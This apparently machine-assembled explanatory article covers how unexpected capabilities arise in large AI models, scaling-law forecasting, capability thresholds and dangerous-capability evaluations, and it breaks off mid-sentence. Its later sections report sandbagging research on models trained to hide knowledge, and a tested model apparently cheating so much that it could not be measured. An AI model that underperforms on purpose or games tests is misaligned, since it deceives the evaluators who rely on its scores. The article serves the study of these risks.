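# Handling unexpected capabilities in large AI models when their internals are poorly understood

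## What counts as an unexpected capability, and why large models produce them

A large AI model is a computer program whose behaviour comes from billions of numbers set during training. The best-known kind, the large language model, takes in text and produces text. With suitable software, it can also run commands, edit files and browse the web. Developers decide how to train a model, but they do not decide each thing it will be able to do, and they find out much of that afterwards. A *capability* is something a model can do under some conditions, even if it usually does not. An *unexpected capability* is one whose kind, strength or timing its developers did not foresee.

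A recent example is Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose language model that the AI company Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) reports that the model could find and exploit "zero-day" vulnerabilities (previously undiscovered flaws) in every major operating system and web browser when a user told it to. Finding a flaw is a different skill from exploiting it, which means turning it into a working attack, for instance by finding an input that corrupts memory precisely enough to let the attacker run code. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, distinguishes between the two skills and judges Mythos Preview a major advance in exploit development.

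Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found a set of flaws in the part of the Firefox browser that runs JavaScript. When Anthropic's researchers had Opus 4.6 turn those flaws into exploits, it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. When they repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it produced 181 working exploits and got partway in 29 more attempts. The test was easier than a real attack because it left out the browser's sandbox, and almost every success relied on the same two flaws, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which reports the model's evaluations. Mythos Preview still did much better than the older models when those two flaws were removed.

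"We did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have these capabilities," Carlini and colleagues write. They attribute the capabilities to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy, which they say also made the model better at patching flaws. Outsiders cannot check the developer's account because the training data are proprietary. The statement also rules out only explicit training, and a model trained on a great deal of code will have been trained on many bugs. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, ran its own evaluations and found the model more capable than earlier ones. Its findings support the claim about the model's strength but do not establish the cause, though the developer's explanation fits what researchers know about how these models learn.

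### How training produces abilities that nobody wrote in

A neural network begins as a mathematical function whose *parameters* are random numbers, according to an introduction by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. To train a language model, engineers run enormous amounts of text through it, and at each point the network gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The training program then computes a penalty called the *loss*, which is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is close to zero if that probability was high, and about 4.6 if it was one in a hundred. A procedure called backpropagation works out whether slightly raising or lowering each parameter would have reduced the loss, and the program adjusts all the parameters slightly in those directions. It repeats this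 with new batches of text for weeks or months.

No one in this loop tells the network that apples grow on trees, or how to carry a digit. But a network that has to predict what follows "347 + 285 =" will have a lower loss if its parameters come to perform something like addition, and one that has to predict the next line of a program will do better if something in it keeps track of what the earlier lines did. After this first stage, developers usually train the model further towards the behaviour they want. Anthropic says it first trained Mythos Preview on public web text, other datasets and text generated by other models, and then did substantial further training to make it an assistant.

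After training, the developer has a file of billions or trillions of numbers and can read every one of them, but no single number stands for an ability. An engineer can explain a car from its parts because people designed each part to do a job. CSET points out that most conventional software is modular in the same way, but a trained network is not. The developer can use these numbers to calculate exactly what the model will output for any particular input, but that means running the model, and there are vastly more possible inputs than anyone could run.

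Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) argue in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* that this open-endedness is one of the main sources of surprise, because whole areas of competence can stay unknown until somebody happens to supply an input that draws them out. One of their examples is AI Dungeon, a game whose makers had adapted OpenAI's GPT-3 for fantasy role-play. Players found inputs that made it discuss any topic, which gave them access to the general model through the game.

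The same researchers describe how average loss falls smoothly as developers add computing power, data and parameters, while performance on a particular task can stay flat for a long time and then jump. The curves for average loss, called *scaling laws*, are regular enough to plan a budget by. Both patterns can occur together because any single task is a tiny part of everything the model might write, and the average is steadier than its parts, just as seasonal averages are steadier than daily weather. A company can therefore predict fairly well how much loss will fall when it spends more on training, without knowing which abilities the model will gain.

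### Emergent abilities

Researchers usually call these leaps "emergence", a narrower term than "unexpected". In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. They plot test scores against the computation used in training, measured in FLOPs (single arithmetic operations). Scores for an emergent ability stay near random guessing up to some scale, then climb well above it. The standard example is three-digit addition. Ganguli and colleagues report that versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got under 1% of the sums right, the 13-billion version got 8%, and the 175-billion version got 80%.

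The scales at which Wei and colleagues first saw an effect vary enormously:

| Ability or technique | Model | Parameters | Training FLOPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight-digit addition, after training to write out the steps | LaMDA | 40 million | 8.9 × 10¹⁹ |
| Three-digit addition and subtraction, from a few examples | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² |
| Maths word problems, with reasoning written out first | LaMDA | 68 billion | 1.3 × 10²³ |
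| Telling whether a word has the same sense in two sentences | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

GPT-3 scored no better than chance on the test in the last row, even at full size. Its developers suspected the network's design and proposed trying a different one. Google's PaLM later passed the test with broadly the same design and more scale, which showed that the developers had misinterpreted GPT-3's flat scores.

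These numbers can change. Wei and colleagues say that better data or methods can make an ability appear at a smaller scale. In one case they report, a team found that training on written instructions helped only very large models, but another team soon got the effect in smaller ones. CSET also notes that the formal definition mentions neither suddenness nor unpredictability, although the paper's argument relies on both. Some researchers think the leaps come from all-or-nothing scoring, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the question as still disputed.

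Emergence describes how an ability changes with scale, while unexpectedness depends on what people predicted, so either can occur without the other. Wei and colleagues listed dozens of tasks on which the largest models of 2022 still scored at chance and called them prime candidates for future emergence. If a later model improved abruptly on one of those tasks, the ability would be emergent but would not surprise a careful reader. An ability that grows gradually can still surprise people if nobody measures it. An ability can also lie unused in a finished model until someone finds the right prompt. For example, people discovered only after training that asking a model to "think step by step" made it much better at mathematics. Deliberately searching for a model's best performance, through prompts, tools or further training, is called *elicitation*.

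Mythos Preview is hard to classify by the 2022 definition. The difference between 2 successes and 181 looks like the steep part of an emergence curve, but it compares two different models, and two points are too few to establish a curve. The skill still counts as unexpected, but on weaker evidence, some of which suggests the opposite.

### Early, stronger than foreseen, or not on anyone's list

People who followed the field were not surprised by the *kind* of skill. The AI Security Institute had been tracking cyber capabilities since 2023. CSET's introduction from the GPT-4 period used almost exactly this case, a model that suddenly becomes able to find and exploit critical software flaws, to show why unpredictable abilities matter. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) named the discovery of "novel zero-day exploit chains" as something to watch, eleven months before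 the announcement. But Anthropic seems not to have foreseen how strong the skill would be. Only a month before the announcement, its staff had written that Opus 4.6 was far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) calls the new model's exploit skill a "step-change". Neither statement is a written forecast that failed, so calling the capability "unexpected" is partly an inference.

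When a skill turns out stronger than foreseen, existing tests can become too easy to measure it well. Mythos Preview solved all 35 challenges that Anthropic used from a public hacking benchmark, in all ten tries at each. The company concluded that the benchmark was no longer very informative and switched to looking for real flaws in real software.

When an ability arrives earlier than expected, people have described the danger and may even have planned the safeguards, but have not had time to build them. For example, ChatGPT had abilities in 2022 that some people had thought were a decade away or impossible, according to *Emergence* (2025). Forecasting contests run by the Berkeley professor Jacob Steinhardt provide better records of such surprises. Researchers who made predictions in 2021 badly underestimated how language models would score on certain tests in 2022. CSET reports that their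 predictions a year later were much more accurate, which is some evidence that forecasters can reduce this sort of surprise with practice.

Researchers can't design a test for an ability they haven't thought of. Clear examples of unexpected abilities are scarce, partly because an ability joins the list of known ones as soon as someone finds it. In one mild example, Ganguli and colleagues were surprised to find that language models could work as simple recommendation systems with very little effort and hardly any purpose-made data. *On the Unexpected Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) gives a reason to expect more. It distinguishes predicting which abilities a model of a given size and training set will develop from predicting every ability such models could ever develop. Researchers can make progress on the first problem by collecting data. The full set of abilities may have no limit,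 and any list of dangers includes only those someone has already imagined.

### What a model can do and what it tends to do

*Propensity* is how readily a model does something it is able to do. A model that can write an exploit may refuse nearly every request for one. Its propensity is then low, but it still has the capability, and a thief who copied its parameters could train the refusals away. For this reason, Anthropic ran its chemical and biological weapons tests partly on a "helpful-only" version of Mythos Preview, which had not been trained to refuse, and reported the highest score that any version reached. The findings about hacking come from a model that people had directed to hack, so they are evidence of capability but little evidence of what the model does unprompted.

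A low propensity for harmful actions does not guarantee a low risk. Anthropic calls Mythos Preview its best-aligned model to date, meaning roughly that it behaves as its developers intend more reliably than earlier ones, but also says that it probably poses the greatest alignment-related risk of any model so far. Anthropic compares it to a seasoned mountain guide, who is more careful than a novice but leads harder climbs in more remote places, so the clients may end up in more danger. Suppose a new model takes a destructive step in one task per million, where the old one did so in one per hundred thousand. If people give the new model twenty times as much work, it will take twice as many destructive steps, and a more capable model can do more damage with each. Anthropic's separate risk report on Mythos Preview accordingly lists usage, capabilities and propensities side by side.

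### Capability thresholds

Most of the leading developers have written down in advance what they will do if a model turns out to be dangerous. These plans center on *capability thresholds*, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the developer has said it will require stronger safeguards. A *safeguard* is any measure that reduces the chance or the harm of a dangerous act by a model or someone using one. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, reaching a threshold had to mean that risk increased meaningfully under the existing safeguards and that they needed to be upgraded accordingly. One threshold was the ability to significantly help someone with, for example, an undergraduate science degree make and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.

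OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two levels of capability. A model with "High" capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before deploying it. A model with "Critical" capability could open unprecedented routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must also have safeguards during its development. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI’s Upcoming Astra AI Shows Major Cybersecurity Breakthroughs* describes the Critical level for hacking as the ability to develop working zero-day exploits in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human intervention.

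The burden of proof matters as much as the threshold level. Under the 2025 policy, Anthropic would treat a model as having passed a threshold unless it could show that the model fell sufficiently short. OpenAI did something similar in August 2026 with its then unreleased model Astra. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company could not rule out the Critical level after preliminary tests and that, before reaching a final classification, it paused any work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules.

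Mythos Preview exposed a gap in these rules. The 2025 policy put cyber operations on a watch list but set no threshold for them, because Anthropic was unsure where to set one and expected that defenders might benefit from the same skills. A year later, under its revised policy, the company assessed Mythos Preview for four risks: two involving chemical and biological weapons, one involving misaligned models and one involving automated research. Hacking was not a separate item. People at the company noticed the problem and limited the model's release, a decision that, according to a footnote in the system card, did not stem from the policy's requirements.

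The frameworks keep changing. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of what its competitors do from what it recommends for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to doing alone. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting its own framework, much of which dates from 2023, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* says such frameworks have also served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

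A newer proposal would rely less on lists. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* suggests that developers stop at successive levels of *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text (mathematically, the exponential of its average loss), and show adequate safeguards before continuing. Such a threshold could trigger a pause even if nobody had thought of the dangerous ability. But Ganguli and colleagues found that perplexity, which changes smoothly, is a poor guide to particular skills, so reaching a threshold wouldn't show developers which abilities to look for. OpenAI would use perplexity alongside other evaluations.

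### The developer's decisions, in order

In OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company divides a model's life into research, internal deployment to its own staff and external deployment, with a safety review before each move to the next stage. Laid along that path, the choices come roughly in this order:

1. Before training, the developer has to forecast what the new model might be able to do, and decide what the model may reach while it trains.
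2. As training proceeds, it has to choose which abilities to test for, and how much effort to spend on eliciting them.
3. It then has to judge what the results prove. A test that finds nothing may mean that the ability is absent or that the testers missed it, and examining the model's internals may or may not help.
4. If a serious danger remains possible, it needs a rule for acting without an answer: treat the danger as real, or estimate its probability and weigh that against the cost of precautions.
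5. It has to decide whether its own employees may use the model, with what access and under what monitoring.
6. Last comes the choice between general release, release to a few and no release for now, along with the conditions for changing course later.

Anthropic's employees appear to have been using Mythos Preview already when the company learned how well it could break into software. Early signs in training had led Anthropic to hold a 24-hour alignment review, its first, before letting staff use the model widely. It opened an early version to them on 24 February 2026. In the public announcement six weeks later, Carlini and colleagues described their findings as the work of the past month.

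## Forecasting what a larger model will be able to do

Anyone planning a large training run can predict one result fairly well before it starts, namely the loss. The most widely used formula, which Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, examine along with its weak points, is:

L(N, D) = ε + a/N^α + b/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens in the training text. Researchers find a, b, α and β by fitting the curve to models they have already trained. The constant ε is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and unlimited text, since nobody can predict with certainty what a person will write next. If α were 0.3, a tenfold increase in parameters would halve the second term, and another tenfold increase would halve it again. Training compute is roughly proportional to N times D, so a developer can also use the formula to decide how to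 split a compute budget between a bigger model and more text.

In practice, developers train a series of small models, fit the curve and extend it. Lourie and colleagues did this with models of 4 to 34 million parameters and checked the result on one of 268 million. The result depended heavily on how thoroughly they tuned the hyperparameters, the settings that engineers choose before training, such as how far each step moves the parameters. With 4 combinations of settings at each size they could see no scaling law, but with 256 they got an accurate one. Extending the curve further is riskier. When they fitted it to different samples of runs, the curves were close together near the data but far apart beyond it, because the estimates of ε varied so much.

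A mistake about scaling has already led developers to train their models on too little text. An influential 2020 study concluded that parameters should grow much faster than data, and developers followed this advice until a 2022 study found that the two should grow at the same rate.

Even with a perfect forecast of loss, a developer worried about misuse would not know when a particular skill will arrive, because the loss is an average over everything the model might write.

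### Do the jumps come from the scoring rule?

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue that most sudden jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose a task needs an answer ten tokens long, and the test gives a point only if all ten are right. If the model gets each token right with probability *p*, and the tokens are independent of each other, it earns the point with probability *p*¹⁰. (Tokens are not really independent, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge, but the approximation reproduces the published curves quite well.)

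| Chance that each token is right | Average number of wrong tokens | Chance that the whole answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 80% | 2 | 11% |
| 90% | 1 | 35% |
| 95% | 0.5 | 60% |
| 99% | 0.1 | 90% |

Performance improves steadily from the first row to the last if a researcher counts wrong tokens, but if they count only perfect answers, it barely changes at first and then climbs steeply. Small tests exaggerate this effect. A model in the first row gets about one answer in a thousand right, so it will most likely score zero on a hundred-question test, and the researcher will conclude that it lacks the ability.

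Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on the GPT-3 family, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Under all-or-nothing scoring, accuracy on longer answers showed the familiar jump. When the researchers rescored the same outputs by how many tokens needed changing to make them correct, the improvement became gradual. When they kept all-or-nothing scoring but generated many more questions, even the smallest model scored above chance. They also examined apparent cases of emergence that other researchers had listed for BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tests. Over 92% of those cases appeared under two scoring rules, exact match and multiple choice, neither of which gives partial credit.

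Stanford HAI's *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* presents this as a possible reason to stop worrying about larger models gaining abilities unpredictably, but that doesn't follow for dangerous abilities. An exploit with nine of its ten steps right still fails, and Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) point out in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* that the measure that matters for policy may be inherently all-or-nothing. Partial credit makes the curve smoother but doesn't change the last column of the table. An attacker can also try repeatedly. With a success rate of one in a thousand, which the small test recorded as zero, the chance of at least one success in a thousand independent attempts is about 63%.

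Finding a smooth curve afterwards is also much easier than using one to forecast. Schaeffer and colleagues fitted their curves to existing models, on tasks that people had already singled out as interesting. A forecaster has to choose the task and the measure in advance, predict the success rate per token, and convert it into a success rate for the whole answer, which magnifies any error. For a 100-token answer, a model that gets 95% of tokens right will produce a perfect answer 0.6% of the time, compared with 37% at 99% and 90% at 99.9%. A forecaster who predicted 95% per token when the true rate was 99% would therefore expect the model to almost never succeed, when it would actually succeed on about one try in three.

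Some jumps also remain when the scoring method changes. Snell and colleagues still found a jump when they scored two standard tests by the probability the model gave to the correct answer. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a 2025 survey, lists further tasks where the discontinuity remains, and objects to the statistic that Schaeffer and colleagues used on BIG-Bench. That statistic divides the total improvement by the median step between one model size and the next. Four models scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% get a value of 8.5, which is too low to count as emergence despite the jump from 20% to 90%.

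The scoring rule therefore accounts for many of the published cases, including arithmetic, but not all of them. The dispute matters less than it seems for planning safeguards, because a skill that improves smoothly per token can still go from useless to useful between two models.

### How well forecasts of single skills work

The best recent case for predictability is *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025), by Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues at Apple. They ran 130 training experiments, with models of up to 17 billion parameters, and scored the models on twelve common benchmarks. They fitted the scores directly to training compute C, without using the loss as an intermediate step. Their formula was −log Q = A/C^α, where Q is the share of questions answered correctly (adjusted for guessing) and A and α differ from benchmark to benchmark.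 They then predicted the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times more compute than any they had used for the fit. The predictions were off by 2 percentage points on average, and by 5.6 on the worst benchmark, a set of maths word problems.

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*. They re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that only 18 of them (39%) showed smooth, predictable improvement as loss fell. On the rest, performance fell as models grew, rose and then fell, varied without a trend, or jumped. The experimental set-up could also affect the trend. Scores on one test of common sense rose steadily in one research group's experiments but went up and down in another's, which used different models, formatting and numbers of answer choices.

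These results conflict less than they appear to. Krajewski and colleagues held the mixture of training data and the ratio of text to parameters fixed. They also excluded every run that scored within five points of chance from the fit, because those scores were too noisy. That is reasonable for predicting how a visible skill will improve, but if every existing model scores near chance, there are no points left to fit. OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4, which Krajewski and colleagues mention, has the same limit. The company predicted an average score on a coding test from runs with a thousandth of the compute, but its small models could already solve some of the problems. Lourie and colleagues drew on only two earlier projects, and they expect that better methods may remove some of the irregularity.

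These experiments also differ from a commercial model because the formulas cover only the first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text. Later training can raise scores a great deal without any change in that stage's compute. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) cites studies in which models with similar compute differed widely for this reason. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) avoids the problem by using release dates and Elo ratings (scores that rank models by head-to-head comparisons) to predict the best performance at a given date. Outsiders can make this forecast without knowing a company's compute, but it applies to the frontier as a whole, not to one company's next model.

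### Chance, and the loss at which a skill appears

Two training runs with the same model size, data and settings can produce models with different abilities, because each run starts from different random parameters. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained hundreds of small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40 digits. At many sizes the models fell into two groups, one that had learned to add longer numbers and one that had not, with few in between. The share of successful runs rose gradually with model size. Anyone who had trained only one model at each size would have seen a jump wherever a successful run followed an unsuccessful one. The two groups remained when the researchers replaced all-or-nothing scoring with a continuous measure, so this is a different effect from the one in the table.

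Repeating the experiment on large models from scratch was too expensive, so the researchers took a language model with half a billion parameters, randomised its final attention layer and its output layer, and trained it further 80 times on a mix of news and multiple-choice exam questions. With 10% exam questions, the runs again split into two groups. A version three times the size did not split, and all 80 of its runs scored around the level of guessing or above it. The skill was modest, since the failed runs had mostly not learned to answer in the multiple-choice format, and randomising two layers only simulates training from scratch. Still, a developer usually trains its largest model once, and if its small models happened to be ones that failed to learn a skill, its forecast will be too low.

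Chance also affects when a skill arrives during a training run. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a public set of models with 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten runs at each of five sizes and copies saved throughout training. On one task, continuing a repeated sequence of numbers, some of the smallest models never learned the skill, while all ten runs at each of the two largest sizes did. Larger models learned it earlier on average, but the timing varied from run to run. When a model did learn it, the probability of the right answer rose sharply between one saved copy and the next. For most of training, those copies were 1,000 steps apart, less than 1% of the 143,000-step run. The jump coincided with a change in what the model attended to. When the researchers transplanted the new attention patterns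 into the copy from just before the jump, that copy gained most of the ability.

Loss may be a more reliable guide to a model's abilities than size or time. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, tested saved copies of their models on two multiple-choice exams. Performance began to improve only once the loss had dropped below a certain value, whether they measured accuracy, the probability of the correct choice or the squared error of the model's probabilities. If such thresholds hold generally, a developer could forecast a model's loss and use it to predict the model's skill.

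Predicting ability from loss faces two obstacles. The first is that the link between them depends on the training data. Lourie and colleagues' 2026 paper relies on earlier evidence that models with equal loss have equal abilities even when their sizes, settings and designs differ, but only if they are trained on the same data. A new generation of models is normally trained on new data. This also complicates OpenAI's suggestion of stopping at successive levels of perplexity, because a level that was safe for one mixture of data may not be safe for another. The second obstacle is that nobody knows where the threshold for a skill lies until some model has crossed it.

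Snell and colleagues found a partial way round this. They took saved copies of a 3-billion-parameter model that did no better than chance on a test, or barely better, and trained them further on examples of the task. The further training brought the threshold forward, so that weaker copies began to succeed, and more examples brought it forward more. By measuring how far the threshold moved with different amounts of data, the researchers could extrapolate back to the case with almost no examples, and so predict the loss at which an ordinary model would pick up the skill. They checked the predictions against larger models:

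| Test | How far ahead the prediction worked, in training compute |
|---|---|
| Exam questions in many subjects | 4.3 times |
| Maths word problems | 3.9 times |
| Judging whether a sentence is grammatical | 2.3 times |
| Common-sense questions | 1.9 times |

On a much harder programming test, which Meta's LLaMA 2 models all failed, they predicted that the skill would appear at about 325 billion parameters, with a range from 250 to 500 billion. They could not check this prediction. They also warn that the method may work less well when a task requires a model to combine many skills. Hacking surely requires this.

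### How forecasters have done

Where there are no curves to extrapolate, people can still make informed guesses, but it is hard to find out how good those guesses were. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* observes that many papers begin by calling progress fast, but few discuss whether anybody predicted it. Checking this requires predictions that people wrote down beforehand.

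The forecasters in Steinhardt's contests, described earlier, were far too low in 2021 and much closer a year later. In December 2024, a forecaster who writes for the blog Planned Obsolescence registered predictions for the end of 2025, including five about benchmarks and one about AI companies' revenue. The benchmark predictions, unlike those in the contests, were somewhat too high, and the revenue prediction was much too low. This is the reverse of the usual complaint that people underrate test scores and overrate practical usefulness, but it reflects only one person's predictions for one year.

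The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI scientists, people from industry, policy researchers, economists and "superforecasters", who have done unusually well in past forecasting. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* covers a round of questions about how AI will affect AI research itself, which some experts believe could set off an explosion of capabilities. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that in April and May 2026, both groups expected AI to have a greater impact than they had expected nine months earlier. Good forecasters revise too, so this doesn't prove that the earlier forecasts were bad. But since expectations can shift within nine months, an expert's forecast that a capability is still some way off is a weak reason for a developer to put off testing for it.

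Most of these questions concern benchmarks, revenue or effects on society. A forecaster can answer all of them correctly and still fail to predict a particular dangerous skill.

### Planning with a weak forecast

A developer that cannot predict when a model will gain a skill can at least decide how often to test for it and what score should prompt action. The longer the gap between tests, the lower that score has to be, because the model can improve more before the next test.

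Suppose the danger level is a 50% success rate at some task, and the developer tests after every doubling of training compute. Under Krajewski and colleagues' formula, doubling the compute divides −log Q by 2^α, where Q is the success rate. If α is 0.5, a model that scores 37.5% at one test will reach 50% at the next, so the warning level has to be lower than 37.5%. If α is 1, it has to be lower than 25%. If better prompts or tools might double the score, the developer should also halve the warning level, in the second case from 25% to about 12%. This calculation assumes a smooth curve, which the developer may not have, and needs a value for α, which the developer would have to estimate from earlier models.

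For a model of fixed size, training compute grows in proportion to the amount of text processed, so the last doubling takes up the whole second half of the run. Testing only at doublings would leave that half unexamined until the end. More frequent tests help, but the jumps that Baherwani and colleagues saw were too quick for any practical testing schedule to give warning. When a skill appears that suddenly, frequent testing mostly shortens the time a model has it without anyone knowing. The developer therefore needs to limit what the model can access during training, whatever the last test showed. It also shouldn't wait until the point in training when a smaller model gained the skill, because larger models tend to gain it sooner.

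A developer can get earlier warning by training a saved copy of the model on the dangerous task, under tight security, and watching whether the copy begins to succeed. Based on Snell and colleagues' results, this warning could come from slightly less than one doubling to two doublings ahead. A developer that tests only at each doubling could miss a warning that comes less than one doubling ahead.

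Partial credit is useful here too, even though only complete success does harm. In the ten-token example, a model that gets 80% of its tokens right completes only 11% of its answers, so a warning threshold for individual steps would be reached sooner. In hindsight, Claude Opus 4.6's skill at finding the Firefox flaws and its two working exploits look like results that should trigger a warning, although Anthropic could not have predicted from either how large the next improvement would be.

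The burden of proof in Anthropic's 2025 policy served as a kind of margin. OpenAI times its safety reviews to its decisions to move a model to the next stage, but a skill can appear between those decisions. A developer also has to test again after each later round of training, because that training can bring out abilities without adding to the compute on which the forecast was based.

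## Testing a model for capabilities nobody trained it to have

A forecast can suggest when to test a model for a dangerous ability, but the testing is still necessary. Testers can't measure danger in general, so they work back from a specific harm to a task that a model can attempt. One of Anthropic's biology tests of Claude Mythos Preview is a good example because the company published both the pass mark and the result.

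### A dangerous-capability test, step by step

The risk in this case was that the model might significantly help someone with basic scientific training to make and use a known biological weapon. Help counts only if it goes beyond what people could already get elsewhere, so developers set a baseline. Anthropic compares its models with the tools available in 2023, and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) uses those available in 2021.

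The testers could not let this harm happen in order to measure it, so they chose a substitute task, writing a complete laboratory procedure for producing a difficult virus. They graded each procedure on a 96-point scale that included 18 critical points, and a mistake on any one of those would make the whole procedure fail. An attacker would need such a procedure, but even a perfect score would not mean that the person who wrote it could make the virus, because the laboratory work is hard even for experts.

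The testers next tried to elicit the model's capabilities, using the "helpful-only" version and giving it search and research tools. For its automated tests, Anthropic also studied the model's failures and rewrote the prompts to address them.

Anthropic recruited biologists with PhD-level training but no background in weapons and gave each 16 hours. The twelve who worked with Mythos Preview made 4.3 critical mistakes on average, and the ten who worked with Claude Opus 4.6 made 6.6. A control group of six who had only the internet did significantly worse than the Mythos Preview group. Mythos Preview made 4.0 when working alone with tools, so the biologists seem to have added little. In an earlier trial, people using the older Opus 4.5 made 5.6, fewer than the Opus 4.6 group. This may be because they could spread their 16 hours over four days instead of three, but with groups of about ten,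 chance could also put two models in the wrong order.

The last step is to compare the result with the threshold. Anthropic would have called the result notable if the average had fallen below 1.8 critical mistakes, but it was well above that. Other tests of the same harm gave more cause for concern. Mythos Preview scored 0.81 and 0.94 on two long virology tasks where the threshold was 0.80, and 0.574 on a set of virology questions where experts averaged 0.221. A panel of more than a dozen specialists gave it a median of 2 out of 4 for usefulness, which was the threshold for concern. Anthropic said it was hard to be confident either way and applied the safeguards.

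A higher threshold, which concerns new weapons far worse than past catastrophes, would have required a third of the specialists to give the model a 4, and none did. Anthropic admits that on a very literal reading of the threshold's wording, Mythos Preview and many other models already give such attackers "significant help" by making them more productive. It says it will probably rewrite the threshold. Some of the uncertainty about whether a model has crossed a threshold therefore comes from how the threshold is worded.

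### Why a score is a lower bound

A model that completes a task without cheating can do the task, but one that fails may either lack the ability or have had a poor prompt, the wrong tools or too little time. OpenAI therefore treats any single round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". There are now some measurements of how far above that bound the true figure might lie.

A *scaffold* is the software that gives a model its tools and feeds the results back to it. Anthropic has a test in which a model tries to make a piece of code run faster. Opus 4.6 achieved a 190-fold speed-up with the standard scaffold and 427-fold with an experimental one. Anthropic equates a 200-fold speed-up with eight hours of skilled human work and 300-fold with forty hours, so changing the scaffold raised the same model's result from just under eight hours of work to more than forty.

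McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, measured the effect of longer runs. They gave six models far more tokens than published tests usually allow, along with repeated chances to submit an answer:

| Test | Usual limit (tokens) | Raised to | Average gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
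| FrontierMath (research-level mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (tasks on a command line) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The first two averages combine widely differing results from individual models, and the FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems. The gains on the two software tests are small partly because the tests' usual token limits are already high. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports a gain of about 25% on those tests when the limit rises from 1 million tokens to 10 million.

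On HealthBench, by contrast, raising the token limit did almost nothing, even though the usual limit is very low. AISI suggests that extra tokens help most where a model can check its own work. On Humanity's Last Exam, models gained 15.5 points when the testers told them whether each answer was right and 8.3 when they didn't. Hackers get this feedback automatically, since an exploit either works or it doesn't. In AISI's own set of short hacking tasks, models solved about 8% of the tasks only after using 10 million tokens or more.

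Fine-tuning, which means training the model a little further on examples of the task, can bring out a skill that a model is withholding. *Activation Flow* (2026) reports on six small models that researchers had deliberately made to hide what they knew. The models answered 5% of a set of four-choice questions correctly. After fine-tuning they got 88%, close to the 92% of the same models when honest. (Blind guessing would score 25%, so the 5% was itself a sign that the models knew the answers and were avoiding them. A real model that underperformed might do it less clumsily.)

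*Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) points out two drawbacks of fine-tuning: it alters the model, and it needs a supply of correct answers. Testing for a dangerous skill this way requires someone to write those answers.

The amount of elicitation needed depends on which attackers the developer is worried about. Under one company's safety framework, the effort should match those attackers' resources. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored this 75% and asked what resources the company was assuming. A developer that plans to publish a model's parameters should fine-tune the model in testing, since attackers will be able to do the same. Mistakes in testing can also lower a model's scores. Late in its work on Mythos Preview, Anthropic found a bug that had limited its models to a fifth of the text they could take in,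 and had to rerun some of Opus 4.6's tests.

### One model, three time horizons

The lower-bound argument assumes that the model's successes were legitimate. In June 2026, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, could not assume this about OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

METR was trying to measure the model's *time horizon*, the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. "Length" means how long the task takes a skilled person, not how long the model runs. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR used over 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day. The tester records how often the model completes each task and fits a curve of this kind:

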